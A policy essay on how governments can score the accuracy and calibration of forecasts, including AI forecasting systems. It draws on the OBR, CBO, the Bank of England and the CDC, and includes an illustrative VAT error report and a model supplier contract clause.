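The UK's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to assess the accuracy of its past fiscal and economic forecasts at least once each financial year. The OBR must publish the assessment, lay it before Parliament and send a copy to the Treasury.

The Act leaves the method to the OBR. The Treasury can issue guidance through the Charter for Budget Responsibility, but the Charter may not prescribe how the OBR makes a forecast or an assessment. This stops ministers from choosing a flattering test. It probably also stops them from using the Charter to make the OBR score its ranges, so a binding calibration requirement would need a change to the Act. The duty covers only forecasts that the OBR prepared. If a tax department or a health agency relies on its own AI system, the duty doesn't require anyone to report how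 well the system performed.

A 2011 European Union directive required member states to evaluate their macroeconomic and budgetary forecasts regularly, publish the results and take them into account in later forecasts. If an evaluation found a significant bias in the macroeconomic forecasts over at least four consecutive years, the government had to act and make its response public. Requiring governments to respond to a pattern of errors is a good idea, but evaluators can't rely on the direction of the errors alone, because an unbiased forecaster has a one-in-eight chance of making four in a row on the same side. Monthly AI forecasts would allow a stricter trigger, since the chance of eight in a row is only one in 128.

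### Splitting an error into causes

The OBR treats each miss as the sum of the four causes it gave for the 2024-25 errors:

outturn − forecast = later policy + economy + reclassification + remainder.

It estimates the first three and finds the remainder by subtraction. It counts later policies at the cost the OBR gave when ministers announced them. To estimate the economy's effect, it uses *ready reckoners*, rules for how much a tax yields when, for example, wages rise by one per cent. Where it has no such rule, it assumes that receipts grow 1.1 times as fast as the economy in cash terms.

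Splitting an error by cause can expose a problem that the total hides. The OBR's March 2024 forecast of income tax and National Insurance receipts for 2024-25 was only £6.5 billion, or 1.4 per cent, too low. Higher earnings and employment than it expected added £13.3 billion to receipts, but a remainder of −£7.0 billion offset about half of that. Most of the remainder came from self-assessment income tax, so the OBR is now reviewing how it forecasts income from partnerships. Onshore corporation tax fell £8.5 billion short of the same forecast, and the economy explained almost none of the gap. The OBR has since modelled small companies separately.

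The OBR also identifies genuine mistakes, which it defines as errors it would have corrected before publication if it had spotted them. These can be hard to tell from weak modelling. About £5 billion of the miss on debt interest in the March 2023 forecast came from a model correction for debt that matured within the forecast period. The OBR lists this under forecasting differences, although it could arguably count as a mistake. The label matters because a mistake calls for better checks, a weak model for a better model, and a shock for a wider interval.

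Forecasters also disagree about what counts as policy. Unlike the OBR, CBO (2026) counts unusual administrative decisions, such as the tariffs of 2025, as forecast error. Its June 2024 projection of 2025 revenue was $334 billion, or 6 per cent, too low. Customs duties accounted for $119 billion of the error, nearly all from new tariffs. The OBR would class the tariffs as later policy, which would cut the error to about $216 billion, or 4 per cent. Neither convention is wrong, but a ministry that could choose between them after the event would choose the one that gave the smaller error.

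The causes of forecast errors are harder to separate for the economy as a whole. In October 2024 the OBR forecast growth of 2 per cent for 2025, but actual growth was 1.4 per cent. Some analysts had argued that the OBR underestimated the boost to growth from extra spending in that month's Budget. The OBR replied that this seems unlikely, since growth fell short of the forecast by about as much as the boost it had assumed. This is weak evidence, as the OBR partly concedes, and nobody can observe how the economy would have grown in 2025 without the Budget. The OBR lists other possible causes of the shortfall, including US trade policy and a shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover, and a large enough shock could have hidden a boost that was bigger than forecast.

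An AI system has an advantage here if the ministry kept a frozen copy, because staff can rerun it and correct one thing at a time:

1. Remove any changes that staff made, which leaves the system's own forecast.
2. Correct mistakes in the input data and run the system again.
3. Replace the economic assumptions with what happened and run it again.
4. Add the announced cost of later policies.
5. Treat the remaining gap as the model's own error.

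The answer can depend on the order of the steps, so a ministry should always use the same one. The third step is the least reliable. A system that predicts receipts only from past receipts has no economic assumptions to replace, so staff would have to use the finance ministry's ready reckoners. A model given conditions unlike its training data, such as the inflation of 2022, may respond badly, and staff would then attribute the model's error to the economy. Staff could also ask a language model why its forecast was wrong, but a plausible explanation written afterwards is not evidence of what produced the forecast.

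### Four measures of past errors

CBO summarises its economic forecasting record with four measures. The table applies them to six invented growth forecasts, with errors of 3.0, 0.4, 0.0, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.4 percentage points. It then gives real results for two-year forecasts of US growth made between 1980 and 2021. Blue Chip is an average of about 50 private forecasts.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented errors | CBO | US administration | Blue Chip |
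|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Mean of the errors, so that highs and lows cancel | 0.2 | About 0 | 0.3 | About 0 |
| Average absolute error | Mean size, ignoring direction | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Root mean square error | Square the errors, average them, take the square root | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Two-thirds spread | Drop the highest sixth and lowest sixth, then take the range | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

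The measures are most useful together. In the invented record, the error of 3.0 could come from a recession that nobody forecast. The root mean square error gives it a lot of weight, while the two-thirds spread leaves it out. An auditor should check the sign convention before comparing reports. CBO subtracts the outturn from the forecast, so a positive error in its growth record means the forecast was too high. The OBR subtracts the forecast from the outturn.

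Comparing forecasters helps show whether anyone could have done better with the information available. Between 1983 and 2018, CBO's five-year forecasts of short-term interest rates were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The administration's were too high by 0.8 and Blue Chip's by 1.3, so all three underestimated the long fall in interest rates. CBO starts each comparison in the first year for which it has all the forecasts, so no forecaster gains by missing a hard year. The 2025 update of CBO's record added the Survey of Professional Forecasters to the comparison.

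According to the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, said that beating the average outside forecast was the wrong standard for the OBR. She argued that such averages are hard to beat and that the OBR, unlike outside forecasters, has to assume stated government policy. This is a fair defence of an institution whose main job is to explain the public finances, but a poor one for an AI system that a ministry bought for its accuracy. If the system does worse than a publicly available average, the ministry needs another reason to keep it, such as detail on individual taxes that outside forecasters don't provide.

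The Bank of England also tests its forecasts for *efficiency*, meaning whether forecasters could have done better by using information they already had. If a forecast that was too low last quarter tends to be too low again this quarter, the forecasters could have learned more from the first error. The Bank found signs of this in its forecasts for GDP, wages and unemployment, and its unemployment forecasts have been too high since 2015. None of the alternatives it tried, including statistical models and a survey of outside forecasters, would have beaten its own forecasts over the past decade. The Bank has published its code, and *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A ministry could run the same test on an AI system's forecasts.

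### The published range

These measures all describe the errors of a central forecast, so they can't show whether outcomes fell inside a published range as often as they should have. CBO uses its past errors to set new ranges, which is different from checking its old ranges against outcomes. The OBR's evaluation compares its 2020 pandemic scenarios with what happened but doesn't count how many outcomes fell inside its fan charts.

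The count would take little work. If an office's 60 per cent ranges are well calibrated, about nine of fifteen year-ahead forecasts should have outturns inside them. Five or fewer would happen by chance about one time in thirty, so even a short record could reveal ranges that are far too narrow.

Outside researchers have begun to score published ranges, as Aikman and colleagues did with the Bank of England's old fan charts. Sometimes there is no central forecast to score. The Bank published only scenarios in April 2026, and Taylor notes one recent precedent, in May 2020. Both rounds came during a crisis, and an auditor who scores only central forecasts would have to skip them.

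CBO has made such checks easier. Its annual transparency report, CBO (2026), lists code released in February 2026 for replicating its accuracy evaluation and for the model that estimates the uncertainty in its forecasts of unemployment, core inflation and long-term interest rates. An outsider could use the model to check whether the stated uncertainty was right, once enough outcomes are known.

Epidemic forecast hubs report errors much better than the budget offices do. Their forecasts are public, so anyone can score them each week, and their end-of-season evaluations report each model's coverage.

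The CDC is less strict about its own seasonal outlook than about the forecasts in its flu hub. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* checks a forecast from August 2025 that combined hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV would peak within 20 per cent of the previous season's peak. The combined peak was within that range, at 16.6 per 100,000 people compared with 19.5. But the CDC had expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to or higher than the previous season's 4.2 per 100,000, and it was 2.0. The RSV peak fell 23 per cent, from 3.9 to 3.0, which the CDC calls "approximately 20%" and counts as consistent with a forecast of "within 20%".

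The outlook also gave 90 per cent prediction intervals for COVID-19 under two scenarios. The CDC acknowledges that the scenarios overestimated the size of the peak, though they got its timing right to within about a week. It plots the intervals beside the recorded rates but doesn't say how many weeks fell inside them. It offers several explanations for the low peak, including immunity from a large summer wave and less testing in hospitals, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The CDC was still candid in publicly reporting a clear failure within months. Its report would be more useful if it gave a coverage figure and compared it with a pass mark set in August.

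### An error report for an AI receipts forecast

The report below combines the OBR's split with the scoring that epidemic hubs use. A ministry would complete a one-page report like this for every forecast. All figures are invented and in billions of pounds.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | VAT model, version 3.1, frozen on 5 February 2024 |
| Forecast | VAT receipts in 2025-26, in cash; issued 14 March 2025 |
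| Published median | 180.0 (system's own median 178.5; staff added 1.5) |
| Published intervals | 50%: 176.7 to 183.3; 90%: 172.0 to 188.0; both allow for later policy changes |
| Outturn | 171.0, first published figure, 22 April 2026 |
| Result | Below the 90% interval by 1.0 |
| WIS (lower is better) | Published forecast 5.5; system without staff changes 4.2; baseline 2.5 |
| Baseline | Last year's receipts plus average growth over two years; median 176.0, 90% interval 164.0 to 188.0 |
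| Causes of the −9.0 miss | Staff adjustment −1.5; input mistake −0.8; economy −2.5; later policy −2.0; reclassification 0; model −2.2 |
| The mistake | One week's receipts entered the January file twice |
| Record so far | Monthly 90% intervals: 19 of 24 outturns inside; four of the five misses were below |
| Action | File totals now checked against the tax office's ledger; monthly intervals widened using past errors; staff changes scored separately; progress report due in November 2026 |
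| Later revision | 171.6 in September 2026; does not change the result |

The baseline far outperformed the system. One year doesn't prove that the baseline is better, since its wide interval happened to suit a bad year, but leaving out the comparison would make the miss look like ordinary bad luck. The staff adjustment also caused the miss, because the system's own 90 per cent interval, from 170.5 to 186.5, just included the outturn.

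Because the note says the intervals allow for policy changes, the forecast should be scored on actual receipts. Without the £2.0 billion cost of later policy, receipts would have been £173.0 billion, which is inside the published interval. A ministry could fairly score the forecast on that figure only if it had promised an interval for unchanged policy. The input mistake should count against the system however the interval is defined, because users planned with the interval they received, whatever the reason it was wrong. Staff should therefore list mistakes among the causes and leave them in the coverage record.

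The monthly record deserves as much attention as the annual miss. A sound system would do this badly or worse about one time in twelve, so the result justifies questions about the system but not its withdrawal. The actions follow the practice of the OBR, which lists its modelling priorities and reports on its progress the next year. For example, when the OBR found that it had been overestimating alcohol and tobacco duties, it lowered its assumptions about consumption in its November 2025 forecast and recorded the change in the following evaluation.

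### When to publish, and which figure to use

CBO published its review of the 2025 fiscal year on 16 January 2026, about fifteen weeks after the year ended. The OBR published its evaluation of 2024-25 in June 2026, nearly fifteen months after that year ended and after two further official forecasts. The OBR had already corrected some models by then. CBO's faster review also has a drawback, because CBO expects to understand the reasons for its revenue errors better as detailed tax data arrive over two years.

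The ministry should publish an AI system's score and coverage within a month of the first outturn, when they can still influence the next forecast, and explain the causes of any errors within a year. It should set both publication dates before it knows the results. The OBR gives the Treasury the final copy of its evaluation only two working days before publication, which leaves ministers little time to press for changes.

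The forecast record should already name the figure that counts as the outcome, because the choice can change how accurate a forecast looks. The Bank of England's forecasts of GDP growth, for example, look better against the first published figures than against later ones, which may be closer to the truth because they include more information. Someone asking how well the Bank understood the economy might prefer the later figures, but a calibration score should use the figure named in the record. The report should show the latest revision beside that figure and say so if it would change the result, without replacing the original score.

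A change of data source causes more trouble than a revision. The CDC fitted its COVID-19 scenarios mostly to hospital admissions inferred from emergency department visits. By the time of the evaluation, those estimates had drifted away from the admissions that hospitals reported. The CDC says that refitting the model to the hospital reports changes little, but the analysis is unpublished. A change of source could also make an AI system look better or worse even if its forecasts stayed the same, so the ministry should score it on both sources while both exist.

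### Selective reporting

A ministry can mislead readers with accurate figures if it reports only its best-performing AI system. Suppose it runs five systems whose 90 per cent intervals contain only 75 per cent of outturns in the long run. Over twelve monthly forecasts, each system has a 16 per cent chance of at least eleven hits, which would look like excellent calibration. If the systems' errors are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is 58 per cent. The true figure would be lower because systems that forecast the same tax usually miss at the same time, but the ministry would still often have a good result to report.

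Error reports should cover every system that issued a forecast, including those the ministry has withdrawn, and show how many forecasts each score is based on. If a supplier replaces a model after a bad winter, the report should keep the old version's errors beside the new version's short record. Accurate totals need as much scrutiny as inaccurate ones. The CDC's combined peak and the OBR's income tax forecast were both accurate overall but contained large errors.

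If a ministry publishes every forecast record on the day of issue, anyone can easily compare the records with the error reports and ask for any missing reports.

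## Who answers for an AI forecast

No single person could have prevented all five causes of the £9 billion forecasting error in the invented VAT report. If a rule makes "the department" answer for the whole error, nobody has a clear reason to fix their own part of it, so the first step is to separate the roles.

### Five roles

| Who | Can fairly answer for | Can't fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
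| The supplier | Coverage of the intervals its system produced, over many forecasts; notice of changes; access to old versions | Bad input data, staff changes, uses the contract did not mention |
| The office that publishes the number | The choice and testing of the system, the published interval, the forecast record | Misses that happen about as often as the interval implied |
| The official who changes the forecast | Each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score | The system's own errors |
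| The minister who uses it | The margin for error in the plan; honest public use of the figure | The outturn differing from the central forecast |
| The auditor | Scoring by the rules fixed in advance, and independence from the forecasters | The accuracy of the forecast |

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to checking its own analysis, sets out similar roles: a commissioner who requests the work, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who signs it off. On small jobs one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. By that standard, a supplier's tests of its own system are part of the analyst's work, and somebody else has to check them. A department also remains accountable for meeting the guide's requirements when a third party does the analysis, so a finance ministry can't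 use its contract to excuse a bad interval.

If the office widens the system's intervals with a conformal correction, or its staff move the central forecast, the supplier is no longer responsible for the published coverage. The auditor should therefore score both the intervals the supplier delivered and those the office published.

Ministers answer for the decisions they base on forecasts. When the OBR puts the chance of meeting a target at 56 per cent and the government misses it, the forecast may still have been sound, and the minister chose to plan with so little to spare. This division of responsibility would change if the system also recommended actions. The OECD's *Public financial management* warns that AI of this kind may shift accountability. A system that tells a hospital when to open a reserve ward relies on an assumption about how bad an overflow is relative to an idle ward, even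 if nobody wrote it down. The hospital should set that ratio itself and have the supplier answer only for the probability.

### Logging human changes

Wired-Gov's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* describes correspondence from before the OBR published its December 2014 outlook. Treasury officials asked for a number of changes that were not corrections of fact, and the OBR accepted some of them. The changes made no material difference to the publication, but outsiders could establish that only because the correspondence survived.

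Under the AQuA Book, analysts should keep a log that records each decision, when and why it was made, and who signed it off. When someone changes an AI forecast, the log also needs to include the forecast before and after the change and the name of anyone who asked for it. For the VAT forecast, an entry might read: "12 March 2025. Median raised from 178.5 to 180.0 and interval moved up by 1.5. Reason: large retailers expected to pay early. Requested by the VAT policy team. Made by the lead forecaster. Signed off by the chief economist."

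An auditor can use the log to test whether staff judgement helps. If changes made no difference on average, each one would have an even chance of improving the weighted interval score. Staff would then improve 17 or more of 24 independent monthly forecasts only about 3 per cent of the time, so that good a record is fair evidence that the changes help, and seven or fewer is fair evidence that they do harm. It seems best to publish the team's score and keep individual names internal, because an official who expects one bad adjustment to be reported in the press will probably stop making adjustments, including useful ones.

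The OECD's *Objective economic assumptions* reports that Germany, Chile, Sweden and Norway have all deliberately used "prudent" forecasts, which the economy is likely to beat, as a buffer. This makes calibration harder to judge. If errors follow a bell curve and officials lower a revenue forecast and its 90 per cent interval by half a standard deviation, coverage drops to about 86 per cent, and about nine in ten misses are above the interval. A ministry that wants a buffer should record it on a separate line of the log or hold a reserve in the budget, so that the auditor can score the unadjusted forecast.

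### What existing rules demand

None of the main rules on government AI, analysis or statistics requires a forecaster to show that its stated probabilities are right. Most AI rules aim to protect individuals from unfair decisions, so they cover a system that scores one benefit claimant but not one that forecasts the cost of the whole benefits system.

**United Kingdom.** The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool with "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". The policy defines this as influence on specific decisions about individuals, organisations or groups. It excludes models that estimate overall demand for a service or predict staffing needs, and a forecast of tax receipts or hospital admissions would normally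 be out of scope too. The standard also exempts arm's-length bodies that don't deal with the public, which probably include the OBR. Where the standard does apply, it has some force because the government has made compliance part of its controls on digital spending, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025).

The AQuA Book covers forecasting models, and its basic rule is "All analysis shall be assured." It uses "shall" for an obligation and "should" for comply or explain. The analyst and commissioner should agree acceptable margins of error at the start of a project. Analysts who run a model repeatedly should also consider whether it "continues to be calibrated appropriately", which the guide calls particularly important for black-box models. This is the closest any UK rule comes to the subject, but it sets no measure or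 pass mark, and "calibrated" may mean only refitted to new data. A department could still write a coverage target into the agreed margins of error without any new law. The UK's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010* already asks for a senior officer to oversee how analysis is governed, in proportion to its uncertainty, and that officer could insist on such a target.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) applies to official statistics, which include the ONS's population projections. Producers must "communicate the uncertainty in estimates" and, where possible, give estimates of error. Publishing an error estimate that later proves badly wrong would not obviously break this duty. But the regulator can remove a statistic's accreditation, so it could in principle act on a poor record. It does not regulate the content of economic models, but it can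 investigate how ministers and officials use them in public, and it expects them not to place "undue certainty" on figures. A minister who promised to meet a target that the government had a 56 per cent chance of meeting would arguably be placing undue certainty on it.

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for executive agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or safety. An epidemic forecast that determined where an agency sent medical supplies could qualify, while a GDP forecast probably would not. The rules don't cover the Congressional Budget Office because it works for Congress.

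Since April 2026 agencies have had to document that they test high-impact systems before use, monitor them and obtain a signature from the person accepting the risk. If a use doesn't comply with these practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies must also plan to stop using a system that performs below an appropriate level, but they decide what level is appropriate. An agency might well comply if it tested a system's 90 per cent intervals, found that they contained the actual outcome only 60 per cent of the time and accepted the risk in writing.

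Agencies that buy language models must include contract terms based on OMB's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. One of its principles is that models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This applies to purchased language models used for any purpose, including budget forecasting. But a model could satisfy it by adding "these figures are uncertain" to every answer, even if the actual figures often fell outside its forecast intervals. For AI purchases in general, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) encourages agencies to obtain documentation that gives them "an adequate means of tracking performance and effectiveness", which a set of past forecasts would provide.

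Canada's federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make administrative decisions about clients or help officials make them. Departments must assess such a system's impact, test it for bias and monitor its results. The directive doesn't cover a projection of the federal deficit, because that isn't a decision about a client.

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. Forecasts of growth, tax receipts or hospital admissions are not on the list. The closest entries are systems that decide whether a person can receive a public benefit, sort emergency patients by urgency or act as safety components in the electricity supply. Providers of listed systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy"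 and declare how they measured it, so even a forecast that qualified would face no explicit calibration test.

The OECD's good practice for budgets comes closest to addressing this subject. It asks that forecasts be "accompanied by an explanation of uncertainty" and that governments disclose their models and highlight departures from earlier assumptions. The guidance is advisory. Of the 36 countries in the OECD's 2023 survey, 32 discussed or quantified the risks to their economic forecasts and 22 did so for their revenue forecasts, but only six published probabilistic forecasts.

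### Four strengths of requirement

To close this gap, a government can require forecasters to disclose their record, comply with a standard or explain why they don't, meet a threshold before using a system, or withdraw a system after it fails.

| Requirement | Cost | Likely gaming | Annual forecasts | Weekly forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose intervals and coverage | Low: a form for each forecast and a short program to score them | Burying a bad figure in an annex; starting the record after a bad year | Works from the first forecast | Works, and staff can automate it |
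| Comply or explain | Low to moderate: a senior official has to write and sign the explanation | Calling every miss an exceptional shock | Best fit, because short records need judgement | Useful as the first step after a bad run |
| Meet a threshold before use | High: one or two seasons of running the old and new systems together | Widening intervals; tuning to the test; choosing easy targets | Weak, except for monthly components | Strong after one full season |
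| Withdraw after failure | Low until it happens, then high, because a replacement has to be ready | Very wide intervals near the pass mark; relaunching the system under a new name | Only for gross failure, after a review | Strong, if a fallback is running |

People game thresholds wherever they are rewarded for landing just on the right side. Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, the Dutch government's forecasting bureau, gave the Treasury Committee an example in May 2026. When the bureau last assessed parties' election manifestos, it replaced decimals with up and down arrows to avoid implying too much precision. The parties realised that an effect of 0.1 was enough for an up arrow.

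A threshold can also be based on judgement. According to the OECD, Slovakia's finance ministry can't make its economic forecast official until at least half of a committee of ten independent institutions judge it prudent or realistic. A committee's vote would be harder to game than a coverage figure, and it works for a country with few past errors to score. But a committee can share the forecasters' mistaken assumptions, just as most British forecasters shared one about productivity, so its approval can't replace a scored record.

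Explanations for missed forecasts tend to lose their value with repetition, so a simple safeguard is to refuse the same explanation twice in a row. A forecaster who blames an unforeseen shock this year and another next year has in effect conceded that the forecast intervals don't allow for enough shocks.

Withdrawal needs the most preparation. If a health agency switched off a failing flu model during a January surge, it would do more harm than the model unless it could switch immediately to the hub's ensemble or a simple baseline. For annual budget forecasts, automatic withdrawal would remove too many sound systems because the track records are so short.

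Disclosure takes little enough effort to require for every forecast, but stronger requirements should depend on how much evidence is available. Weekly epidemic forecasts produce enough evidence to justify a threshold and a withdrawal rule. Annual forecasts produce less, so a comply-or-explain rule suits them better, with withdrawal only for gross failure.

### A model contract clause

A public body that buys its forecasts has to secure most of this in the contract, because it may not be able to get old forecasts or model versions later. The clause below is for a supplier of monthly forecasts for eight taxes.

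1. The supplier delivers each forecast before the outturn is known, as a median with 50 and 90 per cent intervals, marked with the exact version of the system. The department may store, score and publish every forecast, including after the contract ends.
2. Before the contract starts, the supplier hands over every forecast the system has issued for comparable series in the past 24 months, including those from withdrawn versions, and states when its training data ended.
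3. The supplier gives 90 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and keeps the previous version available for 24 months. A change without notice is a breach.
4. Once a year, the department measures the coverage of the 90 per cent intervals, as the supplier delivered them, over the latest 24 months and all eight taxes. The expected band is 82 to 97 per cent.
5. A result outside the band, or an average weighted interval score worse than the agreed baseline's, triggers a review. The supplier replies within 30 days, and a reviewer from outside the forecasting team reports within 60.
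6. The department may stop using the system and end the contract without penalty if coverage is below 75 per cent after the first 12 months, or if two annual results in a row are below 82 per cent.
7. The supplier may not train any model on the department's unpublished data or forecasts without written consent.
8. Payment depends on the supplier meeting items 1, 2, 3 and 7. No bonus or deduction depends on coverage.

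The band in item 4 is based on the number of forecasts. Because errors in forecasts for different taxes tend to occur together, two years of monthly forecasts for eight taxes are equivalent to about 62 independent results. With that many results, a well-calibrated system's measured coverage would fall below 82 per cent about 2 per cent of the time and rise above 97 per cent about 1 per cent of the time. A system whose true coverage was 75 per cent would fall below the band almost nine times in ten, and one at 80 per cent about six times in ten. The same band would suit a season of weekly flu forecasts for every state, which provides a similar amount of information.

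Testing once a year is important because monthly checks would give a sound system many more chances to fail by luck. The 12-month limit in item 6 is a much less sensitive test, meant to catch systems that are badly wrong. A sound system would fail it about 1 per cent of the time, and one with 60 per cent coverage about 96 per cent of the time.

Suppliers are most likely to resist item 3, since they often retire old versions to save money. The department may have to pay extra, or choose a model it can run on its own computers. US agencies have some backing, because an OMB memorandum requires them to ensure that the components needed to operate and monitor a system stay available as long as necessary. The same memorandum is the source of item 7, which also guards against leakage in later tests. Item 8 matches OMB's advice on language models, which is to identify the key requirements as material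 to payment so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

### Wide intervals, small agencies and secret models

The most common objection to any calibration rule is that penalties will lead forecasters to issue uselessly wide intervals. This objection is sound when fines are based on coverage alone. If a contract cut a supplier's fee when coverage fell below 82 per cent, a supplier at 83 per cent with three months left could protect its fee by issuing very wide intervals until the test. The model clause therefore leaves coverage out of the payment terms.

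The clause also penalises widening in other ways. If errors follow a bell curve, a forecaster who makes sound 90 per cent intervals 50 per cent wider raises coverage to almost 99 per cent and worsens the average interval score by about 22 per cent. That could be enough to lose to the baseline. Even if it isn't, a forecaster with coverage that high would break the 97 per cent ceiling about four times in five. Some extra caution would pass both tests, and a ministry can tolerate slightly wide intervals more easily than intervals that miss four times in ten.

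Small agencies may lack anyone who can run such tests. Scoring takes only an afternoon with a spreadsheet, but keeping a complete record is harder. Agencies can share that work. A finance ministry, for example, could score forecasts for all of its agencies, as the CDC's flu hub does for its teams. HMRC, the UK tax authority, has a small team that independently reviews models from across the department, and the Government Actuary's Department offers independent reviews to the whole public sector. An agency that can't keep a record even with this help should probably use a published forecast from a body that can. Exempting small bodies altogether, as the UK's transparency standard largely does, would be a mistake because a small agency can use a forecast to make a large decision.

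An auditor can measure an AI system's calibration using only its forecasts and the actual outcomes, so secrecy about how the system works is not much of an obstacle. When an agency has no access to a high-impact system's code, model or data, OMB requires it to test the system in other ways, such as sending queries and observing the answers. OMB also advises agencies, where practicable, not to make language-model vendors disclose their model weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output), which a calibration test doesn't require.

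Secrecy makes it harder to find out why a system failed, or whether its training text included the outcomes of a backtest. The clause therefore asks for the training data's end date, though a live trial remains the better safeguard. The UK government's transparency policy takes a firm line on commercial confidentiality. Suppliers whose tools inform decisions about the public should be comfortable with the openness expected of public bodies, and departments should say so when they invite bids.

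### Criticism of independent forecasters

The most serious objection is that a failed calibration test would give a minister who disliked a forecast a neutral-sounding reason to attack the people who made it. Independent forecasters are already under pressure. The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry into the OBR in December 2025, after the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned because outsiders had obtained one of its reports before publication. By then the OBR was also facing criticism of its forecasts and its supposed power over the government.

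In conclusions published in September 2026, the Treasury Committee put most of the responsibility on politicians. It found that calls for reform often come from a wish for more money to spend, and it called for the OBR's independence to be protected. Its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, said the OBR's forecasts matter so much because chancellors choose to operate on "razor-thin margins". Van Geest, who had led an external review of the OBR, told the MPs that the British arrangement invites blame. The OBR produces the only official forecast, so it "owns the figure", whereas Dutch governments prepare their own budget forecast beside the bureau's. In the Netherlands a separate body, the State Council, also decides whether a breach of the budget rules is acceptable, so the forecasters never have to judge the government.

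A calibration rule can use the same separation. The auditor reports whether outcomes fell within the forecast intervals as often as stated, and the forecasting office decides which method to change. The minister should have no say in either. A failure should lead to a review of the method, a wider interval or a different model, and never automatically to someone losing their job. UK law prevents the Treasury from dismissing a member of the OBR's governing committee without the Treasury Committee's consent, and a country without such a safeguard should adopt one before it introduces a penalty. The auditor should also score the finance ministry's own forecasts and a simple baseline on the same terms, because a minister will find it harder to call a forecaster incompetent if the ministry's record is worse.

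Independent forecasters should still answer for some things. Hughes resigned over the security of a document, which was within his office's control, and Hillier told him that his resignation showed he took responsibility. Forecast errors are different, because even a sound forecaster will make some. A department can also take a genuine mistake seriously without blaming an individual. When the Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024-25, it investigated internally and then published an independent review, which praised the team for its openness, according to the Government Analysis Function.

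An AI system could make political pressure on forecasts easier to detect. Pressure cannot change a frozen model's output, so if an official alters the forecast under pressure, the published figure will differ from the stored output. A minister might instead press for whichever system forecast the largest surplus. The office would therefore need to choose a system by a test it had fixed in advance, and to publish the forecasts of the systems it rejected.
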